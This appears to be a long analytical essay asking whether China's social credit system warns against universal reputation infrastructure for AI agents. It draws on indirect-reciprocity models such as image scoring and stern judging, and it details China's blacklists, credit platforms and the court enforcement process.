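# Social credit systems as a warning about universal reputation systems for AI agents

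## The argument, and what a reputation system does

An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps for a person or organisation, called its principal, for example by buying goods, negotiating a price or filing documents. When the agents of two principals deal with each other, often with no shared history, each side needs a way to tell a reliable counterpart from one that will take the payment and not deliver. A reputation system is one way to do this. It records past conduct under an identity and shows the record, or a rating made from it, to others who then decide how to treat whoever holds that identity. Credit bureaus and seller ratings on online marketplaces are examples.

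Some writers want such systems to do more than protect buyers. If agents with good records win business, principals will use them more and developers will copy them, while agents with bad records will lose business and fall out of use. Reputation would then influence which kinds of AI system spread. Kristian Rönn, who founded the carbon-accounting company Normative, proposes a very broad scheme of this type in an online summary of his book *The Darwinian Trap*. He describes "a sort of global reputation system" in which all participants sanction those with low scores. His examples are companies, including AI developers, though he thinks the scheme would suit "any type of entity". Doing business with a low scorer would lower a participant's own score. A chip manufacturer that kept supplying a reckless AI developer would therefore risk losing its supply of lithography machines, because the maker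 of those machines would also have a score to protect.

The standard objection points to China's social credit system, a collection of records, blacklists, ratings and local programmes that the government uses to try to make people, companies and officials keep laws and promises. *From Datafication to Data State* finds in it "a state monopoly on behavioral standard setting" and warns against dismissing it as an extreme case that no one will repeat elsewhere. Its darkest forecast is that if the system fully integrates financial credit rating, market regulation and the promotion of official values, a person's data will count for more than the person. Jeremy Daum, in *Untrustworthy*, tells readers that social credit "isn't what you think it is", but he also thinks that China has fewer checks than other places on government experiments with technology. To see which parts of the Chinese case could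 carry over to AI agents, we need to know what a reputation system consists of and why its designers would want it to be large.

### Five parts

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent orders components from forty suppliers, then cancels half the orders after work has begun because prices have dropped and cancelling is free. The agent will face consequences for this only if five conditions are met.

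A reputation system needs an identity that links this month's cancellations to the agent that turns up next month. The identity can attach to the software, the company that runs it or the principal, and the choice matters because a principal can replace a piece of software in an afternoon. Steve Phelps points out in *From Social Brains to Agent Societies* that if anyone can create unlimited agents, any reputation system is open to a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many false identities to distort ratings or escape a bad one.

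A reputation system also needs a record, so somebody has to decide which events to write down, who may report them and what proof a report needs. The system must then share the record, because a supplier's private note about the cancellations protects only that supplier.

Rating turns the record into a judgment. A rating may be as simple as the percentage of orders completed, but even that needs criteria, such as whether a cancellation within the first hour counts. In Rönn's much more elaborate version, participants state in surveys what they value, forecasters bet on how much a given company will add to or take from those things, and a set of weights combines the forecasts into one number.

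The last step is the consequence, such as a refusal to deal, a demand for a deposit, or a worse price. Each reader of the rating may choose its own consequence, or a rule may impose the same one everywhere.

Whoever sets the criteria, holds the records or decides on admission is a controller of the system. One body may do all three jobs, or several may share them. This role is easy to overlook in schemes that look decentralised. Rönn offers his reputational market as an alternative to a surveillance state and says it would replace the opaque weightings of a central authority. But he also says the system needs a "central governance node" with enough influence to make everyone else care about their scores, and for this role he suggests pension funds, which manage $51 trillion in the OECD countries alone.

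### The donation game

These proposals are based on the theory of indirect reciprocity, in which people who help others later receive help from third parties who know of it. In the simpler case of direct reciprocity, you help me and I help you when we meet again. Indirect reciprocity has to work between parties who may never meet twice.

Theorists study it with the donation game. Players pair off at random, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor can pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither gets anything. Each act of help creates a surplus of b − c, so everyone does well if everyone helps. But the donor saves c by refusing. The two will almost certainly not meet again, so the recipient can't repay help or punish refusal, and without reputations, selfish players all refuse.

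The model that put reputations into the game is due to Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. In its simplest form a player has an image score of 1 after helping on its last turn as donor and 0 after refusing. Defectors never help. Discriminators help anyone with a score of 1, refuse anyone with a score of 0, and give strangers the benefit of the doubt. The chance that a player knows its partner's score is q. Cooperation can then be stable only if

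q > c/b.

The condition follows from what a donor gains and loses by refusing to help. In a population of discriminators, refusing saves the donor c but leaves it with a score of 0 until its next turn as donor. A player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, so in a long game it will be a recipient once, on average, before that turn. The new donor then knows the player's bad score with probability q and, if so, withholds b. The expected loss from refusing is therefore qb, and a donor does better by helping when qb is greater than c.

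If c is 1 and b is 5, q must exceed 0.2, so cooperation can survive even when nearly four in five partners are strangers. An agent that warns its counterpart about a wrong account number is in roughly this position, since the warning takes only a moment and the benefit is large. If b is 1.25 and c is still 1, q must exceed 0.8. This is more like delivering the full grade of a material when a slightly worse one would pass inspection. The customer gains only a little more than the honest supplier gives up, so honesty benefits the supplier only if a bad reputation is nearly inescapable.

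The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the game may stop soon, some refusals go unpunished, and Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With q at 0.9, that is about 1.6 rounds when b is 5, and 17 when b is 1.25. There must also be enough discriminators, because below a threshold share of the population they lose to the defectors however good their information is.

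Some evidence suggests that the mechanism works for artificial agents too. In a simulation in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), agents that at first always refused to help learned to help recipients with a good reputation. The programmers had already made them refuse recipients with a bad reputation, so the agents only had to learn that helping the good ones benefited them. Zhu, Lin and colleagues, in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, report that indirect reciprocity is hard to sustain among self-interested agents built on large language models without a reliable reputation system, as we would expect from the inequality when q is low. Cooperation consistently improved when they gave the agents a way to gossip about one another.

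### The pull towards wide coverage

If a registry covers 60% of the counterparts an agent meets, q cannot exceed 0.6. That is more than enough to keep the agent honest in the trade where b is 5, but too little where b is 1.25. A registry operator who wants to keep agents honest in the second trade has to sign up more participants, or join its records to those of other registries and get them to recognise the same identities. If this goes on for long enough, the result is a universal reputation infrastructure, a reputation system whose identities, records and ratings are shared across most sectors, so that conduct in one affects treatment in others.

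Growth of the market also favours a ledger that everyone can read. Nowak and Sigmund ran simulations in which about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act and no one else learned of it. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population, averaged over time, in groups of 20, but 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100, even though the benefit of help was always ten times its cost. The difference was that about half of the smallest group saw any given act, but only about a tenth of the largest did. Unlike word of mouth, a public ledger scales well, which is a large part of its attraction for people who expect millions of agents to trade with one another.

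The model also shows why identities have to last. If indirect reciprocity works at all, discriminators who trust strangers do better than those who don't. *A tale of two defectors* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2003) likewise concludes that selection should favour trust between strangers. But trusting strangers is sensible only if they really are new. A cheat that can change its name after every deal is always a stranger, so its q is zero no matter how many registries share their records.

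The case for penalties by third parties comes from what happens in a population without defectors. Players who help everybody do as well there as discriminators, so their numbers can drift upwards. Once there are enough of them, defectors can exploit them and cooperation collapses, until discriminators recover and the cycle starts again. In the simulations, cooperation lasted much longer without these indiscriminate helpers. On this view, a supplier that serves everyone makes the system vulnerable to defectors, which makes Rönn's penalty for dealing with low scorers easier to understand.

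The model supports the comparative claim that cooperation needs wider coverage when the gain from it is smaller. The 0.8 figure is not an estimate for any real market, because the model has no contracts, courts or repeat dealings. Nowak and Sigmund left out repeat dealings on purpose, and say that direct and indirect reciprocity occur together in human communities. An agent that buys from the same supplier every week can get by with a much lower q.

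### Whom did the agent refuse?

Image scoring cannot distinguish punishment from exploitation, because the score records a refusal to help but not the reason for it. A discriminator that refuses to help a cheat gets a score of 0, just like the cheat. Mistakes make this worse, because if one player fails to help by accident, the next discriminator who knows of it refuses that player and gets a 0, a third refuses the second, and so on. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* credits Leimar and Hammerstein, along with Panchanathan and Boyd, with finding that cooperation based on image scores does not stay stable once such errors occur.

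The fix is to consider the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's action. Under the "standing" rule, which *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* traces to Sugden, everyone starts in good standing and loses it by failing to help someone in good standing. Refusing to help someone who has lost good standing does not harm the donor's standing. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* calls the donor's helpfulness first-order information and the recipient's helpfulness second-order information, and says norms need second-order information to sustain cooperation.

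Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched for such norms systematically. A norm in their sense has two components. One says whether a donor comes out good or bad, given what the donor did, the donor's own standing and the recipient's standing; with two values for each, there are eight cases and so 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The other says whether to help, given the two standings, and there are 16 ways to do that. Of the 4,096 combinations only eight can keep cooperation stable, as *Exploring norms indispensable for both emergence and maintenance of cooperation* reports, on the assumption that the whole population adopts the same norm. Image scoring is not one of the eight. Simple standing and stern judging are, and they differ on one point:

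| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | good | good | good |
| Refused a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | bad | good | good |
| Helped a bad recipient | good | good | bad |

Rönn's rule belongs in the last row. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that evolution in their model favoured the norm under which helping a bad party earns a bad name, with quick forgiveness to balance the harsh punishment. Simple standing works without that penalty, so the theory does not prove that a reputation system must punish those who deal with outcasts.

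Both norms, however, need more records than image scoring does. If a supplier turns away the purchasing agent from the earlier example, the system has to store the refusal, which would go unrecorded in ordinary commerce, along with the agent's name and its standing on that day. That standing depends on how the agent treated other parties and on what their standing was, so the system also has to record who dealt with whom and who turned whom away. Even this record may be incomplete. Panchanathan and Boyd argue that standing strategies also require information about intent, and that indirect reciprocity is highly sensitive to the availability of information. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, add that the observers who assign reputations may not know the reputations of the parties they are judging, which earlier models had neglected.

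Buying agents probably need less second-order information than the eight norms suggest, because they mostly choose their suppliers, whereas nearly all of these models pair players at random. When Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, let players choose whom to help within their group, plain image scores produced almost maximal cooperation. Random pairing had produced cycles of cooperation and defection.

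### The argument in five premises

The cautionary argument from China seldom appears in a form that one could check. Put carefully, it has five premises:

1. Selecting cooperative AI agents needs lasting identities, shared records and penalties by third parties.
2. The same parts can serve to rate people.
3. Once the parts exist, there is pressure to widen who gets a rating and for what.
4. The controller can turn the system to its own ends.
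5. Safeguards against these outcomes either fail or remove the benefit for which anyone wanted the system.

The conclusion is that nobody should build universal reputation infrastructure for AI agents, however useful it would be for keeping them honest.

Premise 1 rests on the theory of indirect reciprocity and can be disputed in cases that theory does not settle, such as repeat dealings and the choice of partners. Premise 2 is a claim about what is possible. Nowak and Sigmund wrote their model with human societies in mind, so this field has already transferred ideas from people to software, and the premise concerns transfer from software back to people.

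Premise 3 is a prediction of function creep, in which institutions gradually extend a system to purposes or people it wasn't set up for. Combined with premise 2, it leads to the fear that ratings of agents will become ratings of people. Premise 4 leads to a separate fear that depends on neither of those premises. A controller that never rated people could still shut the agents of a competitor or political opponent out of trade, which would soon affect the principals behind those agents.

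The argument needs premise 5 to get from "this is risky" to "do not build it". Anyone who rejects the premise can point to the checks that Daum finds missing in China: a healthy civil society, free media, and independent courts. Its defenders can answer that many safeguards work by withholding information. For example, a rule that deleted every record after ninety days would protect an agent, or a person, from an old mistake, but it would also lower q.

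## What China's social credit system is, and the popular image of it

China has no single social credit system, though critics of universal reputation infrastructure cite the country as evidence that such systems spread and come to serve their controllers. In the interview *HAI Fellow Shazeda Ahmed* (Stanford HAI, 2020), Ahmed, who was then finishing a Berkeley doctorate that dealt with the subject, describes social credit as a government effort to make laws more enforceable, chiefly administrative ones such as the duty to pay taxes. Four quite different arrangements share the name, and much of the confusion abroad comes from mixing them up.

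| Arrangement | Who runs it | What it produces | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklists for serious violations | Courts and regulators | A name on a list | Refusals by many agencies and some companies |
| Financial credit reports | The central bank | A borrowing history without a score | Lenders make their own decisions |
| Commercial scores | Private companies | A number for each customer who joins | Waived deposits and similar perks |
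| City programmes | Local governments | Points or grades, in some cities | Mostly small rewards, and in a few places penalties |

The financial reports are the most familiar of the four. The central bank's Credit Reference Center, which opened in 2006, collects borrowing histories much as credit bureaus do elsewhere. By 2019 it held basic records on 990 million people.

Serious penalties come almost entirely from the blacklists. A court or regulator lists someone for a specific act, such as ignoring a judgment, and under joint punishment other agencies then refuse that person certain services. Ahmed says that there are many such lists, and that technology companies act on the ones courts send them rather than drawing up the lists themselves. None of this requires computing a score. A person is either on a list or off it, much like a player in Nowak and Sigmund's simplest model, where scores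 of 0 and 1 were enough to sustain cooperation. So China can have a working reputation system for people even if it has no citizen score.

Regulators also rate companies, using much the same records, and in 2026 the central government announced a common framework for those ratings, according to Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026).

### From credit reports to public morals

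The policy began in 1999, when Huang Wenyun, an entrepreneur in Shenzhen, wrote to Premier Zhu Rongji to propose a personal credit system, as The Wire China reported in December 2023. She was complaining about cheap copies of her educational toys, and had toured eight American cities and interviewed business experts. Zhu approved, and Huang put 300,000 yuan (about $42,000) into a research group under the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Lin Junyue, a sociologist in the group, worked from the texts of 17 American credit laws and later developed the idea of judging businesses by how trustworthy they are.

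The government had practical reasons to listen. Firms owed one another money in long chains, law enforcement was weak, and China had almost no credit reporting. But its leaders also saw a moral crisis. In a 2001 State Council report, top policymakers wrote that the absence of credibility "corrupts public morals" as well as raising the cost of doing business. A year later Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, announced that the country would build a social credit system, and at about the same time he proposed "rule of virtue" as a complement to the rule of law. Chinese policymakers wanted to know whether people and companies keep their word in general, not just whether they will repay a loan, which is what a credit bureau estimates. General trustworthiness is much harder to measure, and it is much easier to add new kinds of behavior to its definition.

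Little came of the plan outside finance for the next decade. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a planning outline that covered government, commerce, social conduct and the courts. By 2020, the country was to have credit records for the whole of society, a working system of rewards and punishments, and the basic laws to support them.

The State Council did not specify a method. Adam Knight, a researcher at Leiden University, told The Wire China that the central government deliberately set only broad limits, and that hundreds of slightly different versions followed. The number of central agencies involved rose from 15 in 2007 to 46 in 2019. Knight found that by then the central government was tracking about 650 city schemes.

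### The centre narrows the policy

Local officials were soon using credit records for many purposes. During the pandemic, Shanghai introduced a blacklist for breaches of Covid rules and recorded 96 infringements in less than a month. Wang Lu, a former official in the central bank's credit rating department, complained in the magazine Caixin that local governments had made personal credit a catch-all for their problems. The vagueness of the concept contributed to this function creep, since almost any misconduct can count as untrustworthy.

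The central government then reversed part of it. From 2019 the State Council issued guidance that limited what could go into credit records, required every penalty to have a basis in national legislation, and reserved blacklists for serious violations. On 25 December 2020 Lian Weiliang admitted that some local schemes had imposed penalties without proper legal grounds. Lian was deputy director of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that leads the policy with the central bank. In December 2021 the government published a national directory of what agencies may record. Under it, agencies may not record religious preferences or petitions to the government, and may record small arrears and fare dodging only when the circumstances are severe.

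Knight says the government pulled back because policymakers and legal scholars were "horrified" to see a city punish people for behaviour that wasn't illegal. Vincent Brussee, who wrote the book *Social Credit*, gives a more self-interested reason. He says officials realised that a system that tried to do everything would fail at its own goals. This weakens premise 3 a little. The pressure to widen the system was real, but the controller also had its own reason to resist, because a record with everything in it is of little use for any particular decision.

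In November 2022 the NDRC and the central bank published a draft law meant to give the whole policy a single legal basis. Brussee thought it added nothing to recent policy documents. Daum called it a "Franken-Law" because it stitched together financial credit, legal compliance and moral conduct. He objects to the idea behind the policy. Its designers hoped that obedience to the law in one area would help predict obedience in others, but when they tried to build a useful system on this idea, the areas turned out to be less closely linked than they had thought.

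Defenders of wide sharing can reply to Daum that a bad reputation deters people even if it predicts nothing. In the donation game, it deters them because they lose future help. Similarly, a tax evader who can't buy a plane ticket has a reason to pay up, even if tax evasion doesn't predict how someone behaves on a plane. But anyone who gives this reply has dropped the claim that the airline is learning something it needs to know. The refusal is then a punishment, and somebody has to justify its severity, as with any other punishment.

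### The 23 measures of March 2025

On 31 March 2025 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council published 23 measures for improving the social credit system. *中共中央办公厅国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见* (Backer, 2025) gives the Chinese text with a rough English translation. Many of the measures concern companies, data and lending. Under one of them, public bodies that break their commitments, for example in procurement or in deals with investors, also get a credit record and face limits on their applications for public funds.

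For individuals, the fourth measure matters most. It lets local governments and departments rate individuals if they have the means, and use the ratings as a reference when giving rewards. The ratings may not include private information or anything unrelated to credit. The measure also calls for faster work on credit management for people in certain occupations, from law, medicine and teaching to domestic service and platform work. So the central government has kept the rating of individuals local, optional and tied to rewards, while calling for closer records on people in jobs where the public depends on their honesty.

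The twelfth measure requires any penalty that takes away rights or adds duties to have a basis in a law, an administrative regulation or a local regulation. But a policy document from the Central Committee or the State Council is enough to allow blacklists in a field. The measure adds blacklists for the property market, the internet, the labour market, and medium- and long-term energy contracts.

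Several other measures would bring China closer to universal reputation infrastructure. Agencies are to share credit information by default. Regions are to recognise one another's ratings and coordinate rewards and punishments. Online platforms are to set up joint restrictions, so that a merchant who cheats on one platform is restricted on others too. A single national system is to handle credit repair.

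Observers disagree about where the policy is heading. In 2023 Knight described a "post-social credit era" in which the idea survived mainly as a way to regulate business, and Brussee thought the project might stall altogether. Backer finds the ambitions of 2014 undiminished in the new measures, though officials now pursue them more cautiously and through law. Brussee's forecast looks wrong for records and blacklists, which the government is extending, but Knight still looks right about the scoring of ordinary citizens.

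### The missing law

The nineteenth measure calls for a social credit law, but there is no sign that the legislature has taken one up. The five-year legislative plan that the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress released in September 2023 puts the law in its second category, for bills that the drafting body should submit once conditions are ripe (translated by NPC Observer, 2023, a website that follows the Congress). In January 2026, NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as not yet enacted.

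The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for the year, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills already under review, 19 due for a first reading, and a longer set for preparatory work. The social credit law is not on any of these lists, even in the version revised on 20 April. A law to reward good Samaritans, listed next to it in the five-year plan, is on the preparatory list.

A bill can still reach the Standing Committee without being on any list, as a revision of the National Defence Mobilisation Law has done. But Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists all ten bills of the August session, and the social credit law is not among them. Xinhua's *China's draft law calls for fair, equitable global anti-corruption governance system* (2026), a report on a different bill in the session that opened on 2 November, does not mention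 it either.

The system as a whole has no law of its own. It depends heavily on Party and government policy documents, which those bodies can rewrite without a vote in the legislature. This probably helped the central government impose limits on the cities quickly after 2019, and it would also make those limits easy to loosen.

### Eighty billion records and no citizen score

The closest thing China has to a central database is the National Credit Information Sharing Platform, which the NDRC has been filling since 2015. It collects data from 46 government agencies. According to The Wire China, this data includes tax arrears, annual reports, utility payments, and entries on blacklists and on "redlists", which name people and companies with exemplary records. In April 2025 Li Chunlin, a deputy director of the NDRC, said that the platform held over 80.7 billion records from 180 million business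 entities, or about 450 per entity (Xinhua, *China enhances social credit system to boost high-quality development*, 2025).

The platform supplies three of the five parts of a reputation system: identities, records and sharing. The system identifies organisations by a unified social credit code and individuals by their national identity card. The NDRC compiles the records and passes them to departments as needed. The platform does not compute a score for each citizen, and the 23 measures do not call for one, though they do provide for a comprehensive evaluation of companies. The courts, regulators and cities that use the data decide any ratings and consequences for individuals, each under its own rules.

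Even the sharing works less well than these numbers suggest. Chen Lei, an official who gathers data in Shandong province, told the People's Daily in 2023 that many departments had complained to his team that their data was on paper and they would have to type it in. Mirjam Meissner of the consultancy Sinolytics says companies sometimes have to contact local authorities to find out their own ratings. In a March 2025 summary from China's State Council, the NDRC itself listed inconsistent rules and insufficient sharing among the remaining problems. Backer blames rivalry among officials in separate silos over who would control the data, the algorithms and the punishments.

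This evidence makes China's experience less reassuring about AI agents. Paperwork and office politics are part of what has kept a universal system from forming there. AI agents' dealings are digital from the start, so a registry for them would not need people to enter records by hand.

### Where the popular image came from

In a 2018 speech, Mike Pence, then the US vice president, called social credit "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". In the popular image, every citizen has a single score, loses points for behavior caught on camera, and is also scored on what they buy and who their friends are.

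The idea of a single score can be traced to several sources. The 2014 outline promised credit records for the whole of society by 2020, and a few cities gave their residents scores. In January 2015, the company now called Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, launched Sesame Credit, which scored each user between 350 and 950. Journalists speculated that Sesame Credit might grow into the national system, which easily led to the idea of a national citizen score due in 2020.

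No such score ever appeared. Ahmed said in 2020 that it did not exist and that there was no talk of creating it. *Social Credit, Überwachung und KI*, Steimer's 2026 report for the German broadcaster ZDF, likewise describes various rating systems at different levels, some connected and some not. The city scores could not simply add up to a national one, because cities used different criteria and did not share their scores.

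China's social credit system doesn't run on the country's surveillance cameras. Steimer describes blanket camera coverage in the big cities, phone tracking and face recognition, which the authorities built up in parallel with the social credit pilots. The two were easy to confuse from a distance. Fan Liang, who teaches at Duke Kunshan University, says that people in the West thought social credit was a "big data" project in which a central system monitored everyone all the time.

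Rongcheng, a coastal town in Shandong, did use points, and it deducted five for jaywalking. But its information came from dozens of local departments and from officials and volunteers who walked around with clipboards. As of 2023, people rather than AI systems still decided on social credit penalties. In 2020 the NDRC also told cities to keep certain offenses, including running a red light, out of personal credit records. This rule matters more than the use of clipboards, which better equipment could replace.

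The popular image of a system that scores purchases and friends goes back to Ant's Sesame Credit. Ant sorted its data into five classes, including users' behaviour and preferences and the online characteristics of their friends, and kept the formula secret. In an interview, Alibaba's technology director suggested that people who played a lot of video games might count as less trustworthy. News outlets around the world reported this as a rule that gamers lose social credit, but no such metric ever came into use.

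Sesame Credit was a private scheme that people chose to join. It was one of eight pilots that the central bank allowed in 2015, partly to see whether companies could judge the creditworthiness of people who had never borrowed. According to Brussee, what it measured had no statistically significant connection with users' ability to repay a loan. The central bank gave none of the eight companies a full licence, and Sesame Credit became a loyalty programme. According to Steimer, users of Ant's payment app, Alipay, now raise their score by uploading a driving licence, stating their occupation, shopping a lot and paying bills on time, and those with enough points can borrow a phone power bank without a deposit.

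So the claim about purchases and friends is partly true of a company's product, but not of a government score. The product was never fully separate from the state, though. Sesame Credit took points from people who had defaulted on court fines, and Steimer points out that Chinese law obliges companies to give the authorities data for security and intelligence purposes, so the state can get Alipay's data whenever it asks.

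She also asked passers-by in Beijing the question, and 20 of 22 did not know what the social credit system was. This agrees with Ahmed's remark that most residents of cities with scoring platforms are unaware of them, but it is anecdotal evidence and not from a representative sample. A group that small would also reveal little about the blacklists. From 2013 to the end of 2018, nearly 13 million people, or a little under 1% of the population, were added to the Supreme People's Court's list. At that rate, about four in five groups of 22 would include no one who had ever been on it.

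### What the correction leaves standing

From 2014, the city of Rongcheng gave each of its 738,000 residents a score and penalised low scores, including by withdrawing subsidies. This was roughly what foreign newspapers described, so people who debunk the popular image go too far when they say, as they sometimes do, that China does not score its citizens. The scheme ran for years before the central government stepped in, and the city eventually made it voluntary and dropped the penalties. Rongcheng was unusual, however. Genia Kostka of the Free University of Berlin and her colleagues studied 62 of the pilots. By 2022, only about half of these had got far enough to keep track of residents and not just businesses.

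The blacklists are also real. A debtor on the court list cannot fly or send a child to private school, whether or not a national score exists. Clement Yongxi Chen, a legal scholar at the Australian National University, thinks the reforms since 2019 missed the main problem. In his view, social credit has created a form of punishment based on a fictional notion of trustworthiness, instead of the normal legal basis of liability. Legislators have since written this notion into many laws and regulations, which Chen says gives the Party and the State Council a tool they can use whenever convenient.

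Even if the debunkers are right about social credit, much of the surveillance people fear in China happens outside it. Steimer interviewed Wang Quanzhang, a lawyer who defended victims of political persecution and members of religious minorities, and who spent five years in prison before his release in 2020. Wang says that 20 to 30 people still watch his home every day in three shifts. He isn't allowed to practise law, his credit card doesn't work, his payment app keeps getting blocked, and officials stop him at the airport when he tries to leave the country.

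Much of this resembles the effect of a blacklist, but Steimer's account doesn't connect it with a credit record. She concludes that China's leadership doesn't need social credit to monitor its citizens' behaviour. If she is right, critics can't fairly count Wang's treatment among the harms of reputation systems. Programmes that offer free parking and waived deposits aren't much reassurance about such systems either, because they don't show what a controller with the Chinese leadership's powers would do with a reputation system if it wanted to silence someone.

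## Blacklists of people in China, from court judgment to removal

The best-known Chinese blacklist of individuals is the Supreme People's Court's list of judgment defaulters, and the process that leads to it starts with an ordinary lawsuit. Suppose a furniture dealer borrows 300,000 yuan (about $43,000) from a former business partner and doesn't repay it. The partner sues and wins, but the dealer still doesn't pay.

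If the dealer has not paid by the judgment's deadline, the partner can ask the court to enforce it. A judge then orders the dealer to pay and to declare her assets, while the court searches for bank accounts, property and vehicles that it could seize. Creditors often need this help. HK01, a Hong Kong news site, reports an enforcement application rate of 38.58% for the civil and commercial cases that the Supreme People's Court presented at a press conference on its work in 2025. According to the court's annual report to the legislature (2026), Chinese courts concluded 10.54 million enforcement cases in 2025, 15.55% more than the year before.

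### The spending order and the blacklist

The dealer now risks two separate measures, which foreign reports often treat as one. A court can restrict her spending as soon as she misses the deadline in its enforcement notice, even if she has behaved honestly. She then cannot fly, travel in a soft sleeper or take any seat on the fastest trains, whose numbers start with G. She also cannot stay in star-rated hotels, play golf, go on holiday, buy property, buy a car she doesn't need for her business, or pay fees for an expensive private school. She can still take slower trains and buses and do her everyday shopping.

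Getting onto the blacklist takes misconduct as well as debt. China Justice Observer's *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts* (2018) explains that courts list debtors who fail to meet an obligation and also engage in certain dishonest conduct. The court's rules, as amended in 2017, give six grounds:

- refusing to pay despite being able to
- obstructing enforcement with forged evidence, violence or threats
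- evading it through sham lawsuits or hidden assets
- breaking the duty to declare assets
- breaking a spending order
- backing out of a settlement with the creditor without good reason

| | Spending order | Blacklist |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Debt unpaid after the court's deadline | Debt unpaid, plus one of the six grounds |
| Main effect | No flights, fast trains or luxuries | The same, plus penalties from other agencies |
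| Normal end | Payment, good security, or the creditor's consent | Payment, or two years on most grounds, which the court can extend by one to three |

A listed debtor also gets a spending order, so people subject to only one of the two measures are usually barred from flying but not listed. A listed debtor can fly only for short periods, when a court suspends the spending order for an emergency such as medical treatment. The court's annual report mentions a debtor who got a suspension by pretending to need a doctor, went abroad to gamble, and was later convicted of a crime.

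Ability to pay is the hardest of the six grounds to judge. A search of the dealer's accounts finds nothing whether she has nothing left or has put everything in her cousin's name. Zhang Jun, the president of the Supreme People's Court, said in his March 2026 report to the legislature that courts do not list debtors who really have no assets, and that they use grace periods for those who are willing to pay and may become able to. Since 2019, courts have been able to give a debtor one to three months before a listing or spending order takes effect.

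### Blocked tickets

Suppose the court decides that the dealer has hidden money, and lists her. Anyone can now find her in an online database. Cao (2026) writes in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* that the database shows names and partly obscured identity card numbers, and that the top court uses this exposure to compel payment. Some courts have gone further. In 2019, the high court of Hebei province launched a mini-program on the messaging app WeChat that showed users the listed debtors within 500 metres.

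The travel ban works through the identity card number, which passengers in China must give when they buy a plane or high-speed train ticket. The courts pass restricted debtors' identity card numbers to the transport authorities, and the booking system blocks the sale. By November 2017 it had blocked the sale of 8.7 million plane tickets and 3.4 million high-speed train tickets, according to Xinhua's *More than 170,000 defaulters banned from senior management positions in China* (2017). By the end of 2018 the totals had reached 17.5 million and 5.5 million.

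Those last two figures are running totals of refused purchases since 2013. They became famous abroad, where some newspapers mistook them for the number of tickets blocked in 2018 alone. The totals count a debtor five times if he tried to book five flights, and leave out debtors who had given up trying. They show that the ban was in wide use by 2018, but they don't measure how many people it affected or how many journeys it prevented.

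Some people get around the restrictions. Cao reports that a debtor surnamed Gu in Jiangsu province still bought plane and fast train tickets and made 25 trips abroad, including to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. With his own account frozen, he linked his father-in-law's and mother-in-law's bank cards to WeChat and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. A court convicted him of refusing to comply with its judgment. Gu couldn't take on a new identity, because China ties bank accounts and tickets to the identity card, but he could use his relatives' identities. Borrowing identities in this way weakens any reputation system whose participants have friends or family with clean records.

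### Relatives

The list names only the debtor, but the penalties can also affect the rest of the household. The ban on paying private school fees affects children who have no part in the debt. The reasoning is that debtors should repay their creditors before paying for an expensive school, and the children can still attend state schools.

Blacklisting has sometimes threatened debtors' children as well. In 2018 Chinese newspapers reported that a university had warned a new student from Zhejiang province that it might not admit him because his father was on the list over a bank debt of about 200,000 yuan. The father then paid. The threat was troubling because it was so effective, since a parent will probably pay sooner to protect a child than to regain the right to fly. In 2019 the Supreme People's Court told lower courts to avoid harming debtors' children as far as possible when they apply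 the school rule.

### One finding, many penalties

Joint punishment of judgment defaulters began with the banks. SHINE's *China to publish blacklist for defaults on judgments* describes an agreement between the court and the large state-owned banks to investigate, freeze and transfer the funds of people who don't pay damages, which was close to ordinary debt collection. In January 2016, 44 agencies signed a memorandum with 55 measures against people on the list, and many of the measures had little to do with finding money. By the time of Xinhua's report, more than 170,000 defaulters could not take senior posts in companies.

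The court enters the dealer's name on the list, and the national platform passes it to agencies, which check applicants against the list before granting a permit, a subsidy or a job. None of these agencies looks at the loan, the judgment or the reason for the listing. In the terms of the donation game, they act on her standing without seeing what she did. This saves a great deal of work, but one judge's mistake reaches every agency just as a correct decision would, and nobody checks whether the combined penalties are reasonable for a debt of 300,000 yuan.

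The central government tries to limit this mainly through two national catalogues, one listing what agencies may record and the other listing the penalties they may impose. According to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026), the latest edition, released in spring 2026, has 13 categories of information and 14 penalties. It replaced the 2025 edition and is valid for two years.

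The numbers are the same as in 2025, when the planning agency and the central bank explained the system in *关于印发《全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025年版）》和《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）》的通知* (2025). That notice sorts the penalties into three classes. Some take away rights or add duties, such as bans on entering an industry, holding certain posts, spending on luxuries or leaving the country. Others only withdraw advantages, such as access to public funding and awards, or increase scrutiny, such as through more frequent inspections. The rest are decisions by organisations outside government, such as a bank's choice to lend more cautiously. Public bodies may not go beyond the catalogue when they take away someone's rights, and no department may create or extend a blacklist on its own authority.

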